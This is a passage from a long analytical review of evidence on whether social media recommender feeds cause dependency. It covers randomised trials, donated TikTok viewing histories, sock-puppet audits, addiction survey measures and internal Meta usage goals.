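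The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although participants weren't paid to set them. About 89% of people with the tool set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit in place more than three weeks after the last survey. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Participants with neither treatment repeatedly underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

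Unlike most experiments in this area, this one also measured something close to dependency. Participants answered 16 questions about behaviour such as losing sleep to their phones or using them for longer than intended, and said how much they would ideally have cut their use. Both treatments improved the addiction scores by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). The bonus narrowed the gap between actual and ideal use by about nine percentage points, and the limits narrowed it by about five. But participants knew which treatment they had, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

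### How 24 minutes becomes 48

The experiment's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Allcott and colleagues calculated this figure in two steps rather than observing it directly.

They started with the effect of the limits in the three weeks after people received them, a reduction of 24.3 minutes a day. They assumed that the limits removed self-control problems entirely. This assumption is cautious because, if some temptation remained, the full effect of temptation would be larger.

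They then used the fading of the bonus effect to estimate how much habit adds. A cut of 56 minutes led to a cut of 19 in the next period, so each minute carries over as about 0.34 minutes. The habit stock keeps roughly 30% of its size from one three-week period to the next, so the direct carry-over falls to about 0.10 minutes in the following period, and so on. If someone uses an app for one extra minute every day, these leftovers eventually add about 0.49 minutes. That increase feeds the habit too, which gives:

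Long-run effect = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This has the same form as the earlier formula for long-run use with a habit stock. Dividing 48 by the starting 153 minutes gives 31%.

The calculation fits badly with the results from the group given limits. If habit doubles the effect of self-control problems, their reductions should have grown as their old habit faded, but they shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Either is possible, but the experiment directly supports a figure of about 16%, and the rest of the 31% depends on a habit effect that didn't appear in the group with limits.

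The estimated amount of use due to self-control problems is higher in most alternative versions of Allcott and colleagues' model, and when the sample is reweighted to resemble American adults. The model also leaves out the possibility that one person's use draws in friends, and including it would raise the estimate.

The effect varies widely between people. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), puts it below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. The brief also estimates that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year. Estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion, so someone can overuse an app and still be better off with it.

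None of this shows how much recommenders contribute to self-control problems. The six categories include web browsers, which have no single feed, and exclude TikTok. A self-control problem with Facebook could come from its ranking, its notifications or having a phone always within reach. The participants were also adults, and short videos took up much less of the typical feed at the time than they do now.

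### Changing the feed itself

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with reverse-chronological feeds (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

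This is good evidence that ranking increases use, but the study's main outcomes were political and didn't include dependency. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people may have spent less time because they lost posts they valued or because they found it easier to stop.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested a more drastic change in India, on a platform similar to TikTok with about 200 million users and a recommender built to increase time spent. For one month, 2 million randomly chosen users received random posts in place of personalised ones, while 6 million kept the normal feed. Total time on the platform fell by 35% among users who received random posts. In a group of active Hindi-language users, the drop was about five minutes a day.

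The number of posts people viewed fell by much less, from 247 a month to 212, or 14%. Together, the two averages imply that people spent about a quarter less time on each post (0.65 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.76). People with random feeds apparently kept scrolling but found less worth stopping for. Kalra concludes that users value personalisation, which is probably true for many of them, since a random feed is a poor product. But the experiment focused on hateful content and included no measure of dependency, and the fact that people spent less time on a worse feed doesn't tell us whether they were glad of the time they spent on the personalised one.

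Unlike many experiments, this one wasn't limited to people who volunteer for studies, because users had agreed to such tests in the platform's terms of service. But the platform changed the feeds of only 1% of its users, so creators had no reason to change what they made. A law that ended personalisation for everyone could have quite different effects.

Switching a ranked feed on may also affect engagement more than switching it off. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, but those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. This may be partly because the ranked feed had led people to follow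 new accounts, whose posts they still saw after switching to the chronological feed.

An experiment that tests for dependency by turning off ranking for a few weeks will understate ranking's contribution if ranking has already built up a habit or a long list of followed accounts. New users would make better subjects, because they have not yet formed habits on the app.

Switching to a chronological or random feed also changes many things at once. In a small study with *WatchLens* (2026), a platform for testing video recommendations, researchers kept the main feed, the interface and a pool of 1,000 short videos the same, and varied only the recommendations on the page where a video plays. When these were similar videos instead of varied ones, people watched for longer in total and watched more videos in a row before returning to the feed. This design separates the recommender's effect from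 that of the features around it. But the study covered only a single session, so it can't show whether anyone was forming a habit.

The largest recent trials come from Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a 60-day trial in early 2025 that divided 8.6 million subscribers between an older version of the company's recommender and the one it was continuously improving. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week trial in which researchers showed eight groups of about a million people more of particular kinds of title, such as films or unscripted shows. Both trials were designed to measure how recommendations affect what people watch, and neither tested dependency. However, they show that a company can randomise its recommender for millions of people over several weeks.

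*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a test on a Chinese video service that separated signs of real interest from signs that people were putting up with a video. A video counted as tolerated if someone clicked on it but watched for less time than they usually would. In live use, more people came back, but they spent less time watching. The researchers think long sessions build loyalty only when people feel their time was well spent. The result fits that explanation, but a higher return rate can't confirm it.

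| Experiment | Change | Duration | Effect on use | Measure of dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, bonus | Payment for using apps less | 3 weeks, plus 6 weeks of follow-up | Down 39% while paid | Addiction scale, ideal use |
| Allcott and colleagues, limits | Self-set daily limits | 12 weeks | Down 16% | Addiction scale, ideal use, demand for limits |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological | 3 months | Substantially less time | None reported |
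| Kalra | Personalised posts to random ones | 1 month | Time down 35% | None reported |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked and chronological feeds swapped | 7 weeks | More engagement after switching to ranked | None reported |
| *WatchLens* | Varied recommendations to similar ones | Single sessions | Longer sessions | None reported |

### Autoplay, limits and friction

Experiments on the features around a feed are usually smaller. Researchers at the University of Chicago studied 76 American Netflix users and found that turning off autoplay reduced average daily viewing and session length. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay did more harm than good, and some who watched less without it may still have preferred to have it, so the result is hard to interpret as simple dependency. The sample is also too small to show much about the minority who struggle most to control their viewing.

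Friction tools add the kind of pause that autoplay removes. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned people different versions of a tool that limited their use. On reaching a limit, some could extend their time at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. If temptation passes quickly, even a two-minute wait should help, because people are then deciding about use in two minutes rather than immediately. The researchers are analysing these differences separately. They note in their 2026 brief that most built-in tools, including Apple's and Google's, let people override a limit immediately.

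That may be one reason so few people use such tools. Only about 5% of people who took the first survey said they already used another app to limit their phone use. Uptake was much higher in the experiment, probably partly because the surveys walked people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use. A platform that puts a similar tool three menus deep shouldn't expect similar results, and low uptake there is weak evidence that its users are content.

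A tool can also target particular apps. According to *Bonsai* (2025), an earlier tool called MyTime led people to spend 21% less time on apps they considered a poor use of time, but did not change their use of apps they found useful. This is closer to what a dependent person would want than a cut in total screen time.

Time saved on one app may go to another. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, about 12 of the 22 minutes a day saved through limits moved to other apps on the same phone. Participants also reported spending about four more minutes a day on the restricted services through other devices. The net reduction was therefore only about six minutes, although these estimates are imprecise. Time did not shift to other apps under the bonus, and the researchers don't know why the bonus and the limits differed.

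A limit may have worked even if people moved to other apps, since they set limits mainly on the apps that tempted them most and may have been happy to spend the time elsewhere. But if someone swaps an hour of Instagram for an hour of TikTok, the problem probably lies partly in something the two apps share, or in the person's circumstances. In Kalra's experiment, the users who had seen the most hateful posts cut their viewing most and reported spending more time on other platforms.

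Aridor (2021) blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones and tracked how they spent their time instead. Participants switched to many kinds of app and to activities away from their screens. After the block ended, the Instagram group used Instagram less than before, and the YouTube group kept spending more time on apps they had installed during the block. Both results fit the idea that past use increases later use, and the second suggests that people can form a habit of using a competitor's app instead.

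Switching to an app without the usual recommendations may not reduce total viewing time. The *SwitchTube* (2026) project compared three versions of a video app, called Explore, Focus and Switch. Explore was the most like YouTube, and the researchers suspect that people used the other two more because they offered something YouTube didn't. They didn't measure time on YouTube itself, so they couldn't tell whether people used the less tempting app instead of YouTube or in addition to it.

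### People who stay because others do

Some people who wish an app would disappear have no self-control problem. They may use it because their friends do, and being the only one to leave would be worse than staying. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer might draw a random price and make them a real offer based on their answers, so anyone who exaggerated could miss an offer they would have liked. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 and Instagram users wanted $47.

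The researchers then asked students about a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participants at their university, including their own. TikTok users would now pay an average of $24 for this to happen, and Instagram users $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off, by their own valuation, if nobody around them had the app.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
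| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Amount offered for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Implied cost of being the only one without it | $79 | $53 |

The last row follows from the other two. Suppose a TikTok user values a world without TikTok at zero. Using it alongside everyone else is worth −$24 to them, and quitting while everyone else stays is another $55 worse, or −$79. They therefore rationally keep using an app that leaves them worse off than if it didn't exist.

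The second question was partly hypothetical, because the mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of this at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely favoured the mass deactivation even more strongly, so doubts about the plan probably didn't produce the result. General hostility to technology doesn't explain it either, because students asked the same questions about navigation apps put a clearly positive value on keeping them. Whether older adults or children would answer the same way is unknown.

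When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without the app why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the study by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users gave it as their main motive. Fewer mentioned addiction.

The people who say in a survey that they wish an app didn't exist will therefore include both trapped and dependent users. Time limits help to tell them apart. A student who scrolls only to keep up with friends gains nothing from limiting their own use, because their friends will carry on without them. The many participants who set limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues must have wanted to change their own behaviour, whatever other people did. A person can have both problems, and each may worsen the other if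 one user's compulsive posting makes it harder for friends to leave.

The trap also gives companies a different motive, since, as Bursztyn and colleagues point out, a firm can gain users by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Their example is the green bubble that marks messages from people without iPhones. A feed could have a similar effect by favouring posts about events that everyone else seemed to be attending. That might be a reason for regulation, but it wouldn't be evidence that the company wanted to make users dependent.

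### The missing experiment

No public experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to recommenders with short and long horizons and then tracked dependency for months. Kuaishou's 100-day live test tracked app use and retention but not dependency. Allcott and colleagues measured dependency well but did not vary the recommender. Some private company tests have since become public, including Meta's Project Mercury and TikTok's trial of its time-limit tool, but neither compared recommenders with different horizons.

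Few academic studies of ranking have lasted long enough to measure its long-term effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares people's engagement-ranked and chronological timelines at a single point in time. Participants were recruited from an online work platform and had to install a browser extension. The researchers say the long-term effects of ranking by people's stated preferences instead are hard to predict, and they call for experiments that track how effects change as users and algorithms respond to each other.

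A large platform could run the missing experiment fairly easily. It could give one random group of new users a recommender trained on the next click or the current session, and another group one trained on return visits over several months. Every few weeks, it would compare how much a sample of users from each group planned to use the platform with how much they actually used it. It could also offer both groups a time limit and see which group wanted it more.

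The second measure matters because people might use the long-horizon feed more just because they like it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive, rather than merely engaging, if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. If the long-horizon group used the app for ten more minutes a day and many more of its members tried to restrict their use, that would directly support the charge that the recommender causes dependency. The companies' account would look much stronger if use rose by the same amount but interest in limits did not increase.

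Such an experiment wouldn't need an enormous sample. If the long-horizon recommender raised the share of dependent users from 5% to 6%, researchers would need about 8,300 completed surveys in each group to detect the increase reliably, by the usual rule of thumb. Netflix put more than 8 million people into a single test. Keeping people in the study would be harder, because those who delete the app after a bad month may also stop answering surveys.

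Researchers can also follow people after a change to their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) placed reminder videos in a random group's recommendations for a week, then tracked those users' app use and night-time use over the following weeks. Night-time use is worth measuring alongside total minutes because few people plan to be scrolling at 3 a.m. Researchers still need to ask users whether they intended to be, since some of them work night shifts.

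## Usage logs, surveys and audits

Most of what outsiders know about recommender systems comes from studying them in use. Researchers collect people's viewing histories, send automated accounts through a feed, or ask users about their habits. Their estimates of the share of Instagram, Facebook and TikTok users who are addicted or have problematic use range from 2% to 27%, partly because researchers count different things.

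### Donated TikTok histories

European data-protection law lets people request a copy of the records TikTok holds on them, and some pass the file on to researchers for a small payment. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) draws on 9.2 million video views from 347 people who shared their records this way. The files show when each video started but not how long the person watched, so the researchers used the time until the next video started as the viewing time and treated any gap over 105 seconds as a break.

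On average, the donors watched for about 29 minutes on their first day in the analysis and 50 minutes after 120 days of use. The number of videos they watched rose from 107 a day to more than 200. Only 26% of the donors had a full 120 days of history, but Zannettou and colleagues found the same growth in that group alone, so lighter users dropping out of the average can't explain the growth.

The sample does favour growth in another way, because everyone in it was still using TikTok in early 2022. It leaves out people who tried the app for a month and deleted it. The analysis also skips days when people didn't open the app. Someone who watched for 30 minutes every day in the first month and 50 minutes every other day in the fourth would appear to have increased their use by two-thirds, although their average across all days fell from 30 minutes to 25. So people who stayed with TikTok watched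 more on the days they used it, but the typical new user may not have started using it more overall.

The Washington Post collected TikTok histories from about 800 American users in 2025. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. The Post's chart ranks people by how active they were at the start (Pasricha, 2025), which can make viewing appear to grow when it hasn't. For example, someone who normally watches for an hour a day but watched for only 20 minutes during exams in the first week would be classed as a light user whose viewing then tripled. The same effect should have reduced the heavy users' viewing time, but it hardly changed, so some of the light users' growth was probably real. *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive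 Viewing* (iPhone in Canada, 2025) reports that TikTok responded by pointing to its screen-time limits and feed filters and did not comment on the specific findings.

A larger study, *Can't Stop Scrolling* by Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues, found the opposite trend. The researchers obtained ten months of logs for 10,111 users directly from a Chinese short-video company, and the number of users they classed as addicted gradually fell. Most of the 10,111 were sampled at random from all the platform's users, old and new, so the result doesn't contradict growth in the first few months. But it counts against the idea that use of such feeds only ever goes up.

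Newer data donations contain more data per person but are not always more informative about growth in use. The 100 TikTok histories in *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, contained a median of 46,600 different videos, or more than 100 a day. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, report that TikTok's export covers only the last 180 days, so it omits the months in which a habit would have formed for anyone who joined earlier.

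### Does personalisation come first?

If the recommender makes people watch more, the feed should become personal before their use grows. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues looked for personalisation in the histories of the same 347 donors. They labelled a recommendation "exploit" if it was connected to something the user had already done, for example if it shared a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked, and "explore" if it was not. For comparison, they used five automated accounts and a randomised baseline.

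By this measure, TikTok was exploiting known interests in 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos. The donors watched a median of about 90 videos a day, so a thousand videos would take about 11 days. Their viewing time kept rising for months, so personalisation came before most of the growth. One would expect this if ranking were creating a habit, but also if people were simply finding more videos they liked.

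Other results from the same donors make the link less clear. If better matching had caused the growth, the donors might have finished more of the videos, but the share they watched to the end stayed at around 45%. They did give more likes. The average number of accounts they followed had also risen from 40 to 350 after 120 days, but the share of their viewing that came from those accounts stayed at about 10%. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that TikTok prioritises time and likes over recommending videos that people will finish. The donors could also have had more free time, or become quicker at skipping.

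Heavy use may also lead to more personalisation, because the recommender learns more about people who watch more. Wang and colleagues found that the users they classed as addicted saw a narrower range of topics, and suggest that long use lets the system personalise more closely. Heavy users would then have the most personalised feeds even if personalisation had no effect on how much anyone watched. To separate these effects, researchers would need to track changes in the same person's feed and use together. According to *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), earlier research had not connected the two.

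### What test accounts can show

An automated test account, sometimes called a sock puppet, is a fake user that follows fixed rules. Because the researcher controls everything the account does, comparing the feeds of two accounts can show what the recommender responds to.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) shows how quickly TikTok's feed adapts. For each of three topics, the researchers had an account search for the topic and watch 25 videos. The account then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest, while another account skipped everything.

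| Topic | Share of feed, account that watched the topic | Share of feed, account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

TikTok filled a feed with sports betting as readily as with cooking. This matters because a person trying to give up gambling might pause on such videos against their better judgement. But the test account watched every betting video because its rules required it to. It couldn't get bored, feel ashamed or decide to go to bed, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have kept watching.

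Findings from test accounts also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits and often failed to reproduce their results. In its tests, watching videos on a topic steadily increased that topic's share of the feed, and watching for longer had a stronger effect. Liking videos made a large difference only after about 1,000 videos. But Vombatkere and colleagues had found that liking and following influenced personalisation most for real users. TikTok may have changed its system between the two studies, or real people's likes may carry information that a script's likes don't.

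Users' viewing histories can show what happens when people try to steer a feed, though with less experimental control. The Washington Post analysed the histories of nearly 900 American users and found that mental health content was "stickier" than many other topics, including politics and cats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Watching one mental health video brought more of them, and they were harder to get rid of than videos on those other topics. It's hard to tell how much of this the algorithm causes, because someone worried about their own mental health may linger on these videos even while trying to avoid them.

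Test accounts might be more useful for studying design intent. A researcher could run two identical accounts for five hours each, one in the afternoon and one after midnight, and check whether anything in the late-night feed would give a user a reason to stop.

### How many users are addicted?

Most surveys use some version of the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale, replacing Facebook with the app they are studying. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, people rate how often they have:

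1. spent a lot of time thinking about the app or planning to use it
2. felt an urge to use it more and more
3. used it to forget personal problems
4. tried to cut down and failed
5. become restless or troubled when they couldn't use it
6. used it so much that their job or studies suffered

Answers run from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), and the usual cut-off is a score of 3 or more on at least four questions. A person can therefore count as addicted by giving the middle answer to questions 1, 2, 3 and 5, without ever having tried to cut down or suffered at work. Only the fourth question, about trying to cut down, comes close to measuring dependency.

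Yang and colleagues gave the scale to 1,590 regular TikTok users in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area, recruited through a website that pays people to take surveys. About 23% met the cut-off, and 17% agreed with the statement "I consider myself addicted to TikTok". The researchers classed anyone who did either as "highly likely addicted". This group made up 27% of the whole sample, the study's headline figure, and 39% of 18- to 24-year-olds.

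Anderson and Wood got a very different result for Instagram. In their survey of 380 American adults, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, including 5% who agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). About the same share of people called themselves addicted in the TikTok study, but there they were outnumbered by those with symptoms. The Instagram sample was roughly representative of American users, with an average age of 44, while the TikTok sample consisted of regular users who answer surveys for money. The studies differed in app, recruitment and participants' age, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap is due to TikTok itself.

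Facebook has produced two estimates of its own. For the first, Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018. The three Facebook researchers avoided the word "addiction" and counted someone as having problematic use only if they reported both serious harm and a problem with control. Any one of these answers counted as serious harm:

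- Facebook hurts their relationships "very much"
- they get less sleep than they want because of it "very often" or "always"
- it hurts their work or school performance "greatly"
- it has a "very negative" impact on their life

To meet the second condition, users had to have "very little or no control" over their time on Facebook, or be "very" or "extremely" concerned about missing posts. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.1% of American users met both conditions. Users under 25 were almost twice as likely as older users to meet both.

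Cheng and colleagues call 3.1% an upper bound because many academic definitions require more symptoms. But dependency could be more common than that, because their definition excludes someone who "sometimes" lost sleep and had only "a little control", even if that person had been trying to cut down for a year. It also includes people who worry about missing posts but have no trouble controlling their time.

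The second estimate was an internal one that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. It put problematic use at 12.5% of users worldwide, or more than 360 million people, according to The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users*. ETCentric's *Research Highlights Effects of Social Media on Mental Health* gives the figures as 10% in the United States and about 25% in India and the Philippines.

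The rise from 3.1% to 10% in the United States isn't evidence that Facebook became three times as addictive, because the two studies used different questions. Meta's head of research replied that the later one also included a question about whether people felt guilty about their social media use, and that its definition was deliberately broad to capture more kinds of experience (Raychoudhury (2021), in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*). That is a reasonable explanation for a higher figure. The Journal's wording, which Slashdot's *Is Facebook Bad for You?* quotes, also refers to "compulsive use of social media" and not of Facebook alone.

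| Survey | Who took part | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | American Facebook users | Serious harm, plus little control or strong worry about missing posts | 3.1% |
| Facebook's later study, via ETCentric | American Facebook users | Broader definition that included guilt | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Regular TikTok users | 3 or more on four of six symptoms | 23% |
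| Yang and colleagues | Regular TikTok users | Calling oneself addicted | 17% |
| Anderson and Wood, via Nature Asia | American Instagram users | Symptoms indicating risk of addiction | 2% |
| Anderson and Wood, via Nature Asia | American Instagram users | Calling oneself addicted, at least somewhat | 18% |

None of these percentages directly measures dependency, and readers can learn very little from one without its definition. Even the lowest would represent a great many people on a service with billions of users.

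### Finding addiction in the logs

Companies have far more usage data than survey answers, so it matters whether usage data alone can identify people with a problem. Yang and colleagues compared the survey answers of 107 people with the usage histories they donated. The "highly likely addicted" group watched TikTok for an average of 87 minutes a day, against 50 minutes for the least affected group. Sessions in both groups lasted roughly eight and a half minutes, but the "highly likely addicted" group came back every four to five hours instead of every nine. They also did more of their watching at night. EU regulators have used both night-time viewing and app openings as evidence.

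These differences between averages were not a reliable way to identify individuals. When the researchers trained software to pick out the users classed as highly likely to be addicted from their viewing patterns, it found only 46% of them, and a third of the people it flagged were in the other groups. A company would have more data, but a contented heavy user and one desperate to stop can leave very similar records.

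This is also a weakness in the Chinese study. Wang and colleagues surveyed only 239 people about addiction and used software to label the rest from their age, gender and viewing. The software labelled about 61% of the 10,111 users as addicted in the most recent month. It was right about the surveyed users 67% of the time on average, compared with 57% if it had labelled everyone addicted. The finding that addicted users watch more is partly circular, since watching more made people more likely to be labelled addicted. The decline over ten months may likewise show only that people watched less. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) goes further and infers addiction from viewing logs with an economic model, which can detect whether past viewing increases later viewing but not whether users mind.

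Facebook's researchers matched survey answers to complete server logs. They found that people with problematic use spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than similar users, but a 7.7% smaller share of that time in the News Feed. These figures imply only about 12% more time in the feed (1.216 × 0.923 ≈ 1.12). People with problematic use also sent 62.7% more messages and spent a larger share of their time looking at profiles. For Facebook in 2018, ranking was probably not the main thing that set these users apart. TikTok could well be different, because most people there just watch the recommended feed.

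The same users rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable than others did, and were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts in the previous four weeks. This is a problem for companies that treat survey ratings as proof that a feed is good for people, because a recommender trained on those ratings would have classified some of its most troubled users as among its most satisfied.

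### Why heavy use and distress go together

In many studies, heavy users are more distressed than light users. This could be because heavy use causes distress or because distressed people use their phones more.

In an invented group of 1,000 people, 200 are distressed for reasons unrelated to their phones. Half of them use an app heavily because it takes their mind off things, and a fifth of the other 800 people also use it heavily. Of the 260 heavy users, 100 (38%) are distressed, compared with 100 of the 740 light users (about 14%). Heavy users are nearly three times as likely to be distressed, although the app has not harmed anybody.

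Suppose the company then improves its recommender, and another 160 contented people become heavy users because they like the videos. The number of heavy users rises from 260 to 420, and the proportion of them who are distressed falls to 24%. Nobody's distress has changed, so a critic would be wrong to cite the rise in heavy use as evidence of harm, and the company would be wrong to cite the lower proportion as evidence that its feed had become healthier.

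Something else may also cause both. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had recently been through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use. They might have been messaging friends for support or looking at an ex's profile, or their Facebook use might have contributed to the breakup. The researchers say their data can't establish the direction of causation. Following people over time helps establish which came first, but a person whose relationship is slowly failing may start spending more time scrolling months before it ends.

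Survey questions about control produce stronger correlations than questions about hours, especially among young people. *Taming the endless scroll?*, a review of research on short videos and young people, describes a study of 249 middle-school students that measured how often TikTok got in the way of things they wanted or needed to do. The correlation between this interference and putting off going to bed was 0.53 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.28 for how much they used TikTok. The difference supports defining dependency by loss of control rather than time spent. But the measures of interference and bedtime delay overlap, since a student who stays up late watching TikTok when they meant to sleep will score highly on both. The correlation also doesn't show whether TikTok weakened students' self-control or students with less self-control were drawn to TikTok.

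Randomised experiments avoid these problems. Allcott and colleagues, for example, gave some people a tool for limiting their own use. Observational studies are better at showing who is struggling and how they use an app, details that can be lost in an experiment's average effect.

### Does the word "addiction" do harm?

Anderson and Wood argue that people overestimate how addicted they are partly because news coverage so often refers to social media addiction. They found 4,383 American news articles from November 2021 to November 2024 containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". In an experiment with 824 adult Instagram users, those who first reflected on their own addiction to Instagram felt less in control of their use than those who didn't, and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

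If this is right, asking people in surveys whether they are addicted may add to the problem being measured. Consistent with this, Facebook's data showed that people with problematic use were 2.1 times as likely to have seen posts about social media or phone addiction, but they could equally have sought out those posts because they were already worried. The experiment measured people's answers after a single prompt, so it can't show that years of headlines have the same effect or that people who feel less in control go on to use Instagram more.

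Two Spanish psychologists commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025). Natalia Martín-María thought its most important practical implication was its case for dropping the word "addictive", but she wanted to see the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30, who tend to use such apps most. Esther Rincón rated the study highly but warned against underestimating the problem. Rincón said that patients rarely come to a clinic saying they are addicted to Instagram, but that clinicians do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school, and that these patients usually have another condition as well.

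Some people appear to make the opposite mistake. Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 adults whose answers on the Bergen scale put them in the addicted group, and many rejected the label. One said that addiction was for a younger generation. The researchers took this as a sign that people can't judge their own condition and that objective measures are needed. But a low cut-off could have included people who browse every evening and are happy with that, and they would have been right to reject the label under the definition of dependency.

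In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson tells readers not to feel bad if they find their social media use hard to control, because "It's designed that way." He isn't defending the companies when he argues about the word.

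## Internal company documents

Many internal documents written by the people who build feeds have become public since 2021. Employees leaked some of them to reporters and to Congress. Most of the rest come from American lawsuits, in which each side can demand the other's files before trial. The documents record the companies' usage goals, what their staff knew about dependency, the decisions managers made with that knowledge, and passing remarks. The decisions are more informative than the remarks, though the remarks attract the most attention.

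### Who selected the documents

The largest collection is *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers for six school districts filed in a California federal court in November 2025. The districts were suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, which had asked the judge to rule for them without a trial. To get a trial, the lawyers had to show only that a jury could reasonably side with the districts. The judge refused the companies' request in the case of Breathitt County, Kentucky (*Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). At that stage a court must resolve doubts about the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial, so the ruling doesn't confirm the lawyers' reading of any document.

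Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the allegations "rely on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The public couldn't check this at the time because the underlying Meta documents were not public, and Meta had filed a motion to strike them. Stone said Meta objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. *‘We’re basically pushers’* (Katzenberger, 2025), a Politico report, describes a related 5,807-page filing in which most of the company documents were missing or appeared only as snippets of longer conversations.

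Opposing lawyers choose which documents to quote, and their selection matters most when the question is how common a view was. If 1% of a company's 50,000 employees thought its product worked like a drug, those 500 people could supply enough alarming messages to fill a brief, while nobody quoted the other 49,500. Selection matters less when one document is enough evidence, such as a target that the chief executive approved. The districts' lawyers also had little reason to quote decisions that reduced usage, such as Facebook's move in late 2017 to show fewer viral videos, which the company said had cut use by about 50 million hours a day.

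### Goals for use

Mark Zuckerberg has told Congress several times, including in 2024, that Meta doesn't give its teams goals for time spent. He said in one of these statements, "I don't give our Instagram team goals around increasing the amount of time" people spend, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Lawyers have since compared that claim with his emails from 2014 and 2015 and with later planning documents. Most of the figures below come from the districts' brief, and jurors in Los Angeles saw the last one in February 2026.

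| Period | Document | Goal or figure |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2014 | Company goals on which Zuckerberg commented | Time spent up 5% |
| 2016 | Company goals | Time spent up 12% |
| 2017 | Strategy for teenagers, sent to Zuckerberg | 15 billion minutes a day across Facebook's apps |
| Second half of 2017 | Instagram goals | Time spent of 28 minutes |
| First half of 2019 | Facebook progress report | Time per daily user "ahead of H1 goal" |
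| 2023 to 2026 | Instagram "milestones" | 40 minutes a day per user, rising to 46 |

Zuckerberg doesn't dispute the early goals. In 2014 he wrote that time spent was the most concerning item on the list. He confirmed the 12% goal in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial). In a deposition recorded in 2025, he said time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" but that Meta had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). In February 2026 he told the Los Angeles jury that he had dropped such goals in favour of "utility and value".

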